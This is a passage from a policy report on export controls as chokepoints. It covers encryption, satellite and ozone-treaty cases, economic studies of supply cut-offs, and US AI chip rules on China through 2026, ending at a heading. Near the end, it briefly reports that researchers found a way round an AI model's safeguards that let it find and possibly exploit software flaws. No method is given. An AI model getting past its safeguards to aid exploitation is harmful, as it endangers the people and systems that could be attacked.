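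Courts then began to question the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the American constitution. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999.

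*Bernstein* did not settle the question, though people often cite it as having done so. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 a different appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that source code is protected speech, but it left room for the government to regulate code for national security reasons. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the matter.

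In January 2000 the administration let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most countries after a one-time review, and lifted most export restrictions on open-source code. Lewis writes that foreign companies had been displacing American software makers until then, but that the American companies outcompeted them afterwards. If so, most of the commercial damage was reversible.

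The controls failed to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, but they probably delayed its spread. For several years the international versions of popular American browsers had deliberately weak encryption, and most users never looked for anything better. A determined government or criminal could easily get strong encryption, so the delay mainly affected ordinary people. The controls also created a lasting security risk. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

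### Satellites

Until the late 1990s, the United States let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites. American experts monitored the launches, and Lewis thinks the intelligence they gathered was valuable. But after Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed, engineers from the satellite manufacturers helped investigate, and members of Congress suspected that the engineers' advice had also improved China's missiles. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons exports, from March 1999.

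Under these rules, a single American part made a whole foreign satellite subject to American control. A European company needed the US government's permission to have China launch such a satellite, and the government wouldn't give it. This gave the United States great leverage over European manufacturers for as long as they needed American parts, but it also gave those manufacturers a strong reason to stop using them.

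The European Union subsidised its own component makers, and European companies began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free". China launched almost no Western-built satellites for about six years. From 2005 it launched several built by the French manufacturer Alcatel, later Thales Alenia Space, which believed they contained no American parts. In 2013 it emerged that an American supplier had wrongly classified some components, and Thales Alenia gave up the ITAR-free label. Even with subsidies and several years, removing every part that comes from a dominant supplier is harder than it looks.

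American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008, according to a widely quoted estimate. Critics of ITAR blame it for most of the decline, and Lewis adds that some smaller American component makers left the business.

The figures can't show how much of the fall the rules caused. The world orders only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can move the shares by many percentage points. European manufacturers had also been merging into larger and stronger companies, and demand slumped when the telecoms boom ended around 2001. The best evidence that the rules contributed is that European companies advertised the absence of American parts as a selling point, which they would hardly have done if their customers didn't care about American licensing. But we can't tell from this whether ITAR accounts for a third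 of the fall or nearly all of it.

It's also unclear how much the controls achieved against China. They kept most Western business away from Chinese rockets, which must have cost China revenue, but China went on developing the Long March into one of the world's most successful launch vehicles. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to a more lenient control list, while keeping its ban on exports to China.

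### Comparing the cases

| | Ozone-destroying gases | Encryption | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or copyable | Physical | Copyable | Physical |
| Suppliers | Fewer than six major producers | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | A few large manufacturers, mainly American and European |
| Harmless substitute | Yes for ozone, though some warm the climate | No, foreign products did the same job | No, European parts did the same job |
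| Did the leading states bind themselves? | Yes | No, strong encryption stayed legal in the United States | No |
| Detecting violations | Possible from abroad, but slow | Nearly impossible once code was online | Easy for a launch, harder for a small part |
| Outcome | Nearly 99% phased out by 2022 | Most controls dropped in 2000 | Rules eased in 2014, after European suppliers had grown |

Substitution had opposite effects in these cases. A refrigerator maker that switched to another gas advanced the treaty's aim. A foreign bank that switched to a Finnish encryption program, or a European manufacturer that replaced an American component, defeated the policy. Substitution also works against a government that wants to hold back a rival in AI, since the rival's substitute for a banned chip does the same work. For a general slowdown, the equivalent of a harmless substitute would be a safer kind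 of AI that earned developers about as much money. Nobody yet knows whether such AI is possible.

Montreal is also the only one of the three cases in which the leading states restricted themselves, and the only clear success. This doesn't show that self-restraint produced the success, since governments may have been willing to bind themselves because doing so was cheap. Dugoua notes that game-theoretic models predict agreements only when they cost the players little, but she argues that the treaty made the transition cheaper by stimulating research, which allowed governments to agree to deeper cuts later. Still, no country wanted CFCs for their own sake, or feared that a rival with more of them would become more powerful. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that even climate policy would enjoy such favourable conditions, because its costs would fall heavily on a few industries. The costs of a general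 AI slowdown would also be concentrated, falling heavily on a few very rich companies.

The three cases differ in at least five respects, so they can't establish which difference mattered most. Choosing them for their contrasts also makes the pattern look neater than it would in a larger set. Writers on technology policy often choose examples in a more partisan way. Lewis lists failures, including controls on drones and imaging satellites, but gives successes a single sentence, with the know-how for military jet engine components as the example. Supporters of international agreements cite the Montreal Protocol just as readily.

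The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more examples of technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, an early Soviet computer network and a proposed bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered also ended without a bomb. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember dangerous weapons better than cancelled projects.

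Maas's collection shows that states don't always build whatever they can, but it has its own selection problem because he was looking for restraint. Governments dropped many of the projects because they were expensive, impractical or of little use, not because they were dangerous. Maas thinks restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to pay off, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public, and that these conditions are weaker or absent for AI. A fairer test of chokepoints would compare the outcomes of every known case in which a supplier cut off an input.

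## Statistical studies: what happens when an input is cut off

Economists have measured the effects of several cut-offs, but they haven't compared every known one. Most of their studies use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare changes in a group of firms or industries that a cut-off hit hard with changes in a similar group that it barely touched. If patents rose by 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, they attribute the 30-percentage-point difference to the cut-off. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a worldwide boom in patenting. The method works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the cut-off, which researchers check by looking at the years before it.

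Comparisons between firms in the same country also can't measure an effect of the cut-off that reaches all of them, such as a national subsidy programme set up in response.

### Two shocks to the cotton trade

During the Napoleonic Wars, France tried to keep British goods out of its empire. British mills spun cotton by machine, and French spinners had struggled to compete with them. The blockade was more effective in some regions than in others, for reasons unrelated to their cotton industries. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) compares these regions and finds that the better-protected ones added more mechanised spinning capacity. They kept their lead in spinning, and their industrial output per person stayed higher into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. An earlier version of the paper shows that France and Belgium still had larger spinning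 industries in 1850 than Continental countries that had not been protected.

French spinners had lost a competitor rather than an input, and the machines they adopted already existed in Britain. Juhász gives two warnings about applying the result today (American Economic Association, 2017). First, multinational firms now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so a country may catch up without protection. Second, protection helps only countries that are behind the technological frontier. A similar effect is still possible in China's chip industry, because it is behind the frontier and export controls block some of the technology transfer that would otherwise make protection unnecessary.

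In the 1860s the American Civil War cut the supply of Southern cotton to Britain's mills, which had to use lower-quality Indian cotton instead. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) found that inventors responded with new technology suited to Indian cotton. As the new machines made Indian cotton more useful, its price relative to American cotton recovered to the pre-war level, even though Indian cotton had become relatively plentiful.

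This is good evidence that a shortage can change what people invent. But few countries could have been better placed to adapt than Britain, because India already grew cotton and Britain was the world's leading maker of textile machinery.

### The rare-earth shock of 2010

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts and lighting. In 2009 China mined 98% of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats in disputed waters, China reportedly stopped shipments to Japan. Prices rose tenfold for some elements and 45-fold for cerium. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization. They won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas the next year.

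In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues measured how exposed each manufacturing industry was. They multiplied the amount of each rare earth it needed, directly or through its suppliers, by a score for how hard that element is to replace. They also used a language model to identify, among about 30,000 patents, those that helped users get more from rare earths or do without them. In one of these, the Korean firm Daesung Electric redesigned a position sensor to work without rare-earth magnets and gave the price rise as its reason.

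Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more of these patents after the shock (roughly 3% to 12%, based on the standard error). Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which compounds to about 3% by 2018. Inside China, the more exposed industries showed no clear gain in these patents or in exports.

These comparisons are between industries, so they don't show that the restrictions left other countries better off. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade. In the model, other countries lose considerably if technology is held fixed, but nearly all of the loss disappears if firms can direct their research towards using less of the rare earths. This finding depends on the model's assumptions much more than the patent result does.

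The study also accounts for innovation, which the simple substitution formula leaves out. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour is well below 1 in many industries, so other inputs can't make up for a deep cut. But the difficulty of substitution also makes it more profitable to invent ways of using less. If engineers halved the amount each product needs, every remaining tonne would do the work of two. Output in the earlier example of an 80% cut at an elasticity of 0.5 would then rise from 33% of its old level to 57%.

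Demand for electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare-earth magnets, was growing in the same years and could also have caused the surge in patents. Alfaro and colleagues adjust for demand and subsidies. They also point out that the surge faded after China lifted its quotas in 2015, which would not have happened if demand had caused it.

Users of rare earths adapted much faster than new suppliers appeared. A processing plant in Malaysia, already approved before the crisis, started production in 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California shut down when its owner went bankrupt, and reopened only in 2018. China still does about 90% of the world's processing and was able to restrict exports again in 2025. China seems to have kept its chokepoint by ending its earlier restrictions after five years, because cheap supply returned before most potential rivals were established.

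### Chinese firms under American controls

Economists have studied two American measures against China in most detail. A 2007 rule required licences for certain goods if they might help China's armed forces. The Entity List, which dates from 1997, names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Officials normally refuse licences to the Chinese firms on the list. About 1,100 Chinese organisations are now listed.

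*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the 2007 rule. Three other studies examine the Entity List: *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024); *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025); and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026).

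| Study | Chinese firms studied | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of controlled goods, 2000–2013 | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List firms with regular patenting, 2006–2021 | Patent applications down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on China's stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Patent applications and research spending up |
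| Albertson and colleagues | 149 Entity List firms, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33% |

Liu and colleagues have the neatest comparison. The American government's draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, and a review then removed 18. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only goods in the removed ones. The first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and its imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the loss. Research rose within two years, mostly at private firms, and patenting rose more at firms that had patented before.

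Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also increased their patenting in those fields by 361%, but from a low base, rising from about 0.02 patent applications per supplier a year to 0.09. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 invoices, so firms that had become successful suppliers by then are probably over-represented.

Reviewers considered military value and whether other countries sold the same goods when choosing the 18 categories to remove, so the selection was not random. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier research, patents still rose, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Their data end in 2013 and can't show whether the inventions replaced the lost imports.

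The whole decline in patents that Cao and colleagues found came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners patented as much as before, or more. A cut-off seems to give firms a reason to invent, but it can also separate them from people who were helping them do it. Firms with the largest stocks of earlier patents lost less, which again suggests that existing skill matters. Differences in which firms were sampled may also explain why Zhang and colleagues, and several other studies, found more patenting after listing. Patent counts are a rough measure, since a minor improvement counts as much as a breakthrough.

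A firm can also patent more while its business shrinks. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, found large losses of revenue and jobs but no significant effect on firms' solvency. Electronics and computer firms seem to have been hurt fastest. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed firms had enough data, and each had to have reported results for at least three years after its listing, so the study misses firms that closed quickly. Some listed firms may also have moved business to new affiliates that the study doesn't cover, which would make the losses look larger than they were.

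### What suppliers lose, and who sells instead

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of the same controls on American firms. When the government restricted sales to a Chinese customer, the share prices of the customer's American suppliers fell by about 2.5% relative to what the wider market's movements would predict. This amounts to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. These sums are investors' estimates of the profits the suppliers would lose in the future.

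The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Over the next three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell compared with similar firms that also exported to China. The targeted Chinese firms found new suppliers at home and bought more from existing suppliers outside the United States.

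It is less clear whether these losses weaken American technology. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed their innovation. But the AI boom raised demand for chips in the same period, which could easily have hidden any damage. A critic of the Crosignani study argues in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* that lost profits are the wrong measure, and that the greater danger is that foreign competitors take the sales and help China reach the frontier sooner.

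*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares monthly trade in products under American export controls with trade in similar products and trade with other destinations, up to August 2024. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment rose by 66.2%, or about $11.5 billion a year, with the largest increases from the European Union (139%) and Japan (65%).

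American exports of equipment didn't fall significantly, so foreign firms can't simply have taken over American sales, as they would have if a supplier coalition had collapsed. Bonnet and colleagues think China was responding to the prospect of tighter restrictions, which suggests stockpiling. China was also expanding its chip production under plans that predate the controls. The study's trade categories are too broad to separate the most advanced machines from older ones, so the 66% figure doesn't measure how much China's most advanced production gained.

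### Nuclear assistance and the threat of sanctions

Nuclear weapons offer far fewer cases than trade does, so political scientists compare countries year by year. In 2009, Matthew Kroenig found that states were more likely to get the bomb if they had received sensitive help, such as a bomb design or an enrichment plant. The same year, Matthew Fuhrmann found that even peaceful nuclear cooperation made a weapons programme more likely, especially in countries that faced military threats. If Fuhrmann is right, supplying reactors in return for inspections is itself risky. The main weakness of both studies is that governments that want a bomb have more reason to seek nuclear help. Researchers can adjust for military threats and wealth, but not for secret intentions, which they can't observe.

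The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions look ineffective because their successes are invisible. Suppose ten governments consider building a nuclear bomb, and the threat of American sanctions persuades eight not to start. The other two go ahead because they depend little on the United States or don't believe the threat. The United States then imposes sanctions on both, and neither stops. A study that counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of zero, although the policy had worked in eight cases out of ten.

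The record fits this explanation. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, and from then on countries that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue a bomb. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014) uses the cases of Pakistan and Taiwan to show that a credible threat can also stop an existing programme, if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

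But dependence on the United States often comes with American protection, which gives a country less reason to want a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in the same years. Miller's argument is still a useful warning against judging export controls only by the targets that defied them. It gives less reason for hope about controls on China's chip industry, because China was already committed to building that industry.

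### From cotton and magnets to lithography

The usual argument is that cut-offs create rivals, and there is good evidence that they at least make buyers try to find alternatives. Buyers start looking within a year or two, and the measured rise in patenting ranges from a few per cent in the rare-earth study to about 40% in the study of the 2007 rule. But these studies mostly measure research and patents, which are a long way from a working substitute. An EUV machine, for example, needs a light source, mirrors and positioning systems that work together with extreme precision, and thousands of firms with 40% more patents between them may still be unable to build one.

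Cotton mills and magnet users also had alternatives. Britain could buy Indian cotton, and French spinners could copy machines that already worked elsewhere. An electric car can use ordinary ferrite magnets if its maker accepts a motor about 30% heavier. A chipmaker without EUV can use older DUV machines, but these become less adequate with each new generation of chips, and there is no second EUV supplier to buy from or learn from.

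Other differences make replacement more likely in China's case. China is one of the few countries with a home market large enough to support a complete set of chip toolmakers. About thirty organisations there are working on advanced lithography, according to American Affairs. The effort is unlikely to fade as the rare-earth patents did, because Chinese firms can't count on the controls ending. So far they have replaced the easier parts first. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes growing market share for Chinese equipment makers, while Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) reports that the lack of ASML's best machines still limits advanced production.

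It will be hard to measure how much of this effort the recent controls caused. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the decisive change in China's chip strategy to the ZTE ban of April 2018, not to the much broader controls of October 2022. A study comparing the years before and after 2022 would include four years of China's response in its baseline, and would tend to underestimate how much American controls had encouraged China to replace foreign technology.

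## The chip controls on China since 2022: rules, allies, leaks and retaliation

Before October 2022, American technology controls on China mostly covered named companies, such as ZTE, or goods with military uses. The rules issued that month restricted AI chips and the machines that make them, with the aim of limiting the whole country's ability to build advanced AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has revised the rules repeatedly since then. Most revisions closed a gap in an earlier version, though in 2026 the government reopened one.

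### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that was very fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. BIS scored arithmetic speed by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The thresholds were a score of 4,800 and a data exchange rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. So did the newer H100, which scored about 15,800.

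Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. The slower connections made it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but the hardware kept most of its value.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. BIS dropped the data-exchange speed test, so a chip that scored 4,800 needed a licence however slow its connections were. It added a limit on performance per square millimetre, which covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The rule also applied to foreign offices and subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which could otherwise have bought the chips outside China.

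Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only 2,368 but had faster memory than the H100. Running a finished model, known as inference, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was good for inference despite being weak for training. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

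The A800, H800 and H20 were all legal. Any numerical limit gives a manufacturer a reason to build the best chip that falls just below it, and if regulators limit the wrong property, that chip can be almost as useful as the one it replaces.

### Memory, machines and contract chipmakers

China also has its own AI chip designers, led by Huawei, and limits on Nvidia's products gave them more customers. To hold these designers back, the United States had to restrict what they needed to make chips. The 2022 rule already covered equipment for advanced factories and barred Americans from helping such factories in China without a licence.

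In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software. The bureau also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. The foreign direct product rule, which the United States has used heavily against China's chip industry, lets the government treat a foreign company's product as subject to American law if it was made with American technology. This let the government restrict memory that Samsung and SK Hynix made in South Korea without waiting for South Korea to pass its own rule. But news of the plan had circulated for months, and Chinese companies had used the time to stock up on memory.

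Another gap was in contract chipmaking. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, yet in October 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI chip found that TSMC had made its processor. The order had come through another design company, which TSMC then stopped supplying. In January 2025 BIS responded by requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise.

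This was a sensible fix, because only a few factories have to do the checking. It came too late to stop the processors already delivered, which China could not easily have made in such numbers itself.

### A worldwide licensing system that never started

The most ambitious rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. About 18 close allies could have bought them with almost no restrictions. Most other countries would each have had a quota of roughly 50,000 H100s up to 2027, though companies that accepted security standards could have got more. China and other countries under an American arms embargo would still have been barred from buying them.

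The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, describes the rule's aim as giving chips to buyers willing to accept safety and security measures while keeping advanced AI from malicious actors. The rule would have made access to chips conditional on a very large scale. It would also have made smuggling through third countries harder, because countries with quotas would have had fewer chips to spare for resale.

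The rule also created the first controls on model weights, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the controls covered only closed weights, which developers keep secret. A licence requirement could not restrict weights that anyone could already download.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and allies. Many countries facing quotas were friendly to the United States and resented their lower rank. The rule's history suggests that conditional access becomes politically difficult when it applies to everyone, even if most buyers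 can meet the conditions.

Abandoning the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion for a year. The rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for foreign units of Chinese companies, and exporters asked whether that requirement had disappeared too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that it still applied. A subsidiary in Malaysia with a parent in China needed a licence, as it had since November 2023. But data centres operating in good faith could keep using the chips they already had until the bureau told them otherwise.

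### H200 sales under conditions

In January 2026 the government loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to sell China chips as good as the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The bureau would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse.

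Chips had to score below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit, and their memory had to deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and its memory delivers 4,800. AMD's MI325X is just below both limits, while Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well above them. The memory limit suggests that BIS had learned from the H20.

An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

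- Sales of a product to China can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell at most 500,000 to China.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment before it leaves the United States.
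- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.

This is conditional access in form, but most of the conditions protect American supply. Apart from existing bans on military users and uses, they have little to do with what the buyer does with its chips. For example, they don't require a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to report a large training run. The 50% cap limits China's purchases only relative to America's, so China can buy more H200s if American companies do.

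The strategic case for the sales depends partly on what Chinese buyers would do without them. Supporters argue that each H200 sold takes a customer from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia's software. The rise in Chinese research after earlier cut-offs gives this argument some support. Opponents reply that China can't yet make enough good AI chips, so imports add to its total computing power instead of replacing domestic chips. Both effects could occur at once, and the supporters' argument would become stronger as Chinese factories expanded.

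### Renting instead of buying

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad and use them to train models. Older export law covered the movement of goods, software and know-how, and a customer who logs in to a computer remotely receives none of these.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS considers licence applications case by case. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or face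 restrictions on future supplies.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million on the same scale it uses for single chips, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together towards it. At the speeds used earlier in this report, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations and about two years to repeat the training of GPT-4. But they could hold about 47 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. The threshold therefore prevents frontier training while leaving room for a modest business running finished models.

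The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones and concentrates these countries' chips among companies that Washington can give orders to. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

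By the end of 2026, a Chinese company that wanted to use H200s faced different treatment depending on where they were.

| Route to an H200 | American policy |
|---|---|
| Import from the United States into China | Case by case, with the January 2026 conditions |
| Import into China from a third country | Presumption of refusal |
| Install in the company's own data centre abroad | Presumption of refusal |
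| Rent abroad, above the threshold | The data centre or its supplier needs a licence, case by case |
| Rent abroad, below the threshold | No licence needed under the remote-access rule |

This arrangement is strange if the aim is to watch how Chinese companies use the chips. The United States can inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China, yet its policy is more favourable to an H200 going to China. The policies make more sense as several decisions made by different people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence".) Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. The bureau's wording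 suggests that the Commerce Department wanted some distance from the rule.

The rule has two likely weaknesses. One is an exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The same chips can run a recommendation system or train a language model, so someone has to check what they are being used for. Vaynman and Volpe's work on arms control suggests that such checks will be difficult or intrusive. The other weakness is that the rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. It does avoid the claim that computing time is itself an export, because it restricts the chips in a data centre based on whom the data centre serves.

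### How much gets through

In diversion, unlike remote access, the chips themselves reach a forbidden user. Diversion was illegal all along, so nobody publishes reliable totals. The evidence comes from trade records, prosecutions and estimates that combine many kinds of clues.

Trade records can reveal gaps between where a company bills its customers and where its goods go. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Such a gap can have an innocent explanation, because many international companies handle their invoices in Singapore and have goods delivered elsewhere, including to the United States. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but not to measure how much is smuggled.

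Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would be too few for a timely frontier training run. 30,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months, and the median estimate is more than four times that number. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, and chips scattered across the country can't easily work as one cluster.

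Another estimate is that the restricted chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, this would be about a million H100s, or fewer chips if many are newer models that draw more power. This total accumulated over several years, so it can't be compared directly with the number smuggled in 2024. It would also be a poor measure of smuggling if it included chips that China bought before they were restricted.

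Prosecutions provide firmer evidence, but they cover much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth roughly $390 million. Either investigators find only a small part of the trade, or the estimates are too high. The second explanation is plausible, but it would be surprising if the police had caught most of the smugglers.

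The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought around $2 billion of Nvidia's chips within a few years. Stan reports that American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. Enforcement is difficult even when the buyer is conspicuous, because a company could legally buy chips for Southeast Asian data centres and rent them to Chinese customers. Large purchases and Chinese customers therefore did not prove a crime, and investigators had to establish where the chips were and who ultimately controlled them. The November 2026 rule makes ultimate control matter for rented chips too, which should remove one innocent explanation for future purchases on this scale.

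Smuggled chips cost more, take longer to arrive and may come without the manufacturer's support, so the controls can hinder buyers even when some shipments get through. A frontier developer also needs more chips each year, so it can't rely on one delivery the way a Soviet shipyard could rely on a few smuggled milling machines.

### An order against the model itself

In June 2026 the US government tried to control finished AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide, including to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable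 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order to cut off foreign users arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

Anthropic objected that the method was narrow, that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It also argued that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

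The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it. It lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. According to DW, the commerce secretary wrote in a letter that the order was lifted because Anthropic had agreed to several steps, including proactively looking for and fixing security risks. Fable 5 returned to customers around the world on 1 July, while Mythos 5 went only to government-approved American organisations. OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the government's request.

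The order's legal basis was uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters requiring licences for chips or equipment going to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

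The order took effect within hours, far faster than any chip rule, because one company ran the models on computers it controlled. But it was much cruder, since Anthropic had no ready way to tell a Chinese intelligence officer from an ordinary American user. If Anthropic was right about competing models, an attacker could have switched to one of them.

The episode is also evidence on whether a government could slow its own AI industry. The United States stopped a leading American company from selling its best models, which many people would have thought politically impossible. But the order covered the release of two models, not the development of new ones, and it lasted less than three weeks. It ended when the government and the company agreed on terms, much like those of a licence. The November 2026 rule then deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including its unused licensing category for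 model weights. This left the government with voluntary arrangements and the threat of another private letter as its means of controlling models.

### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

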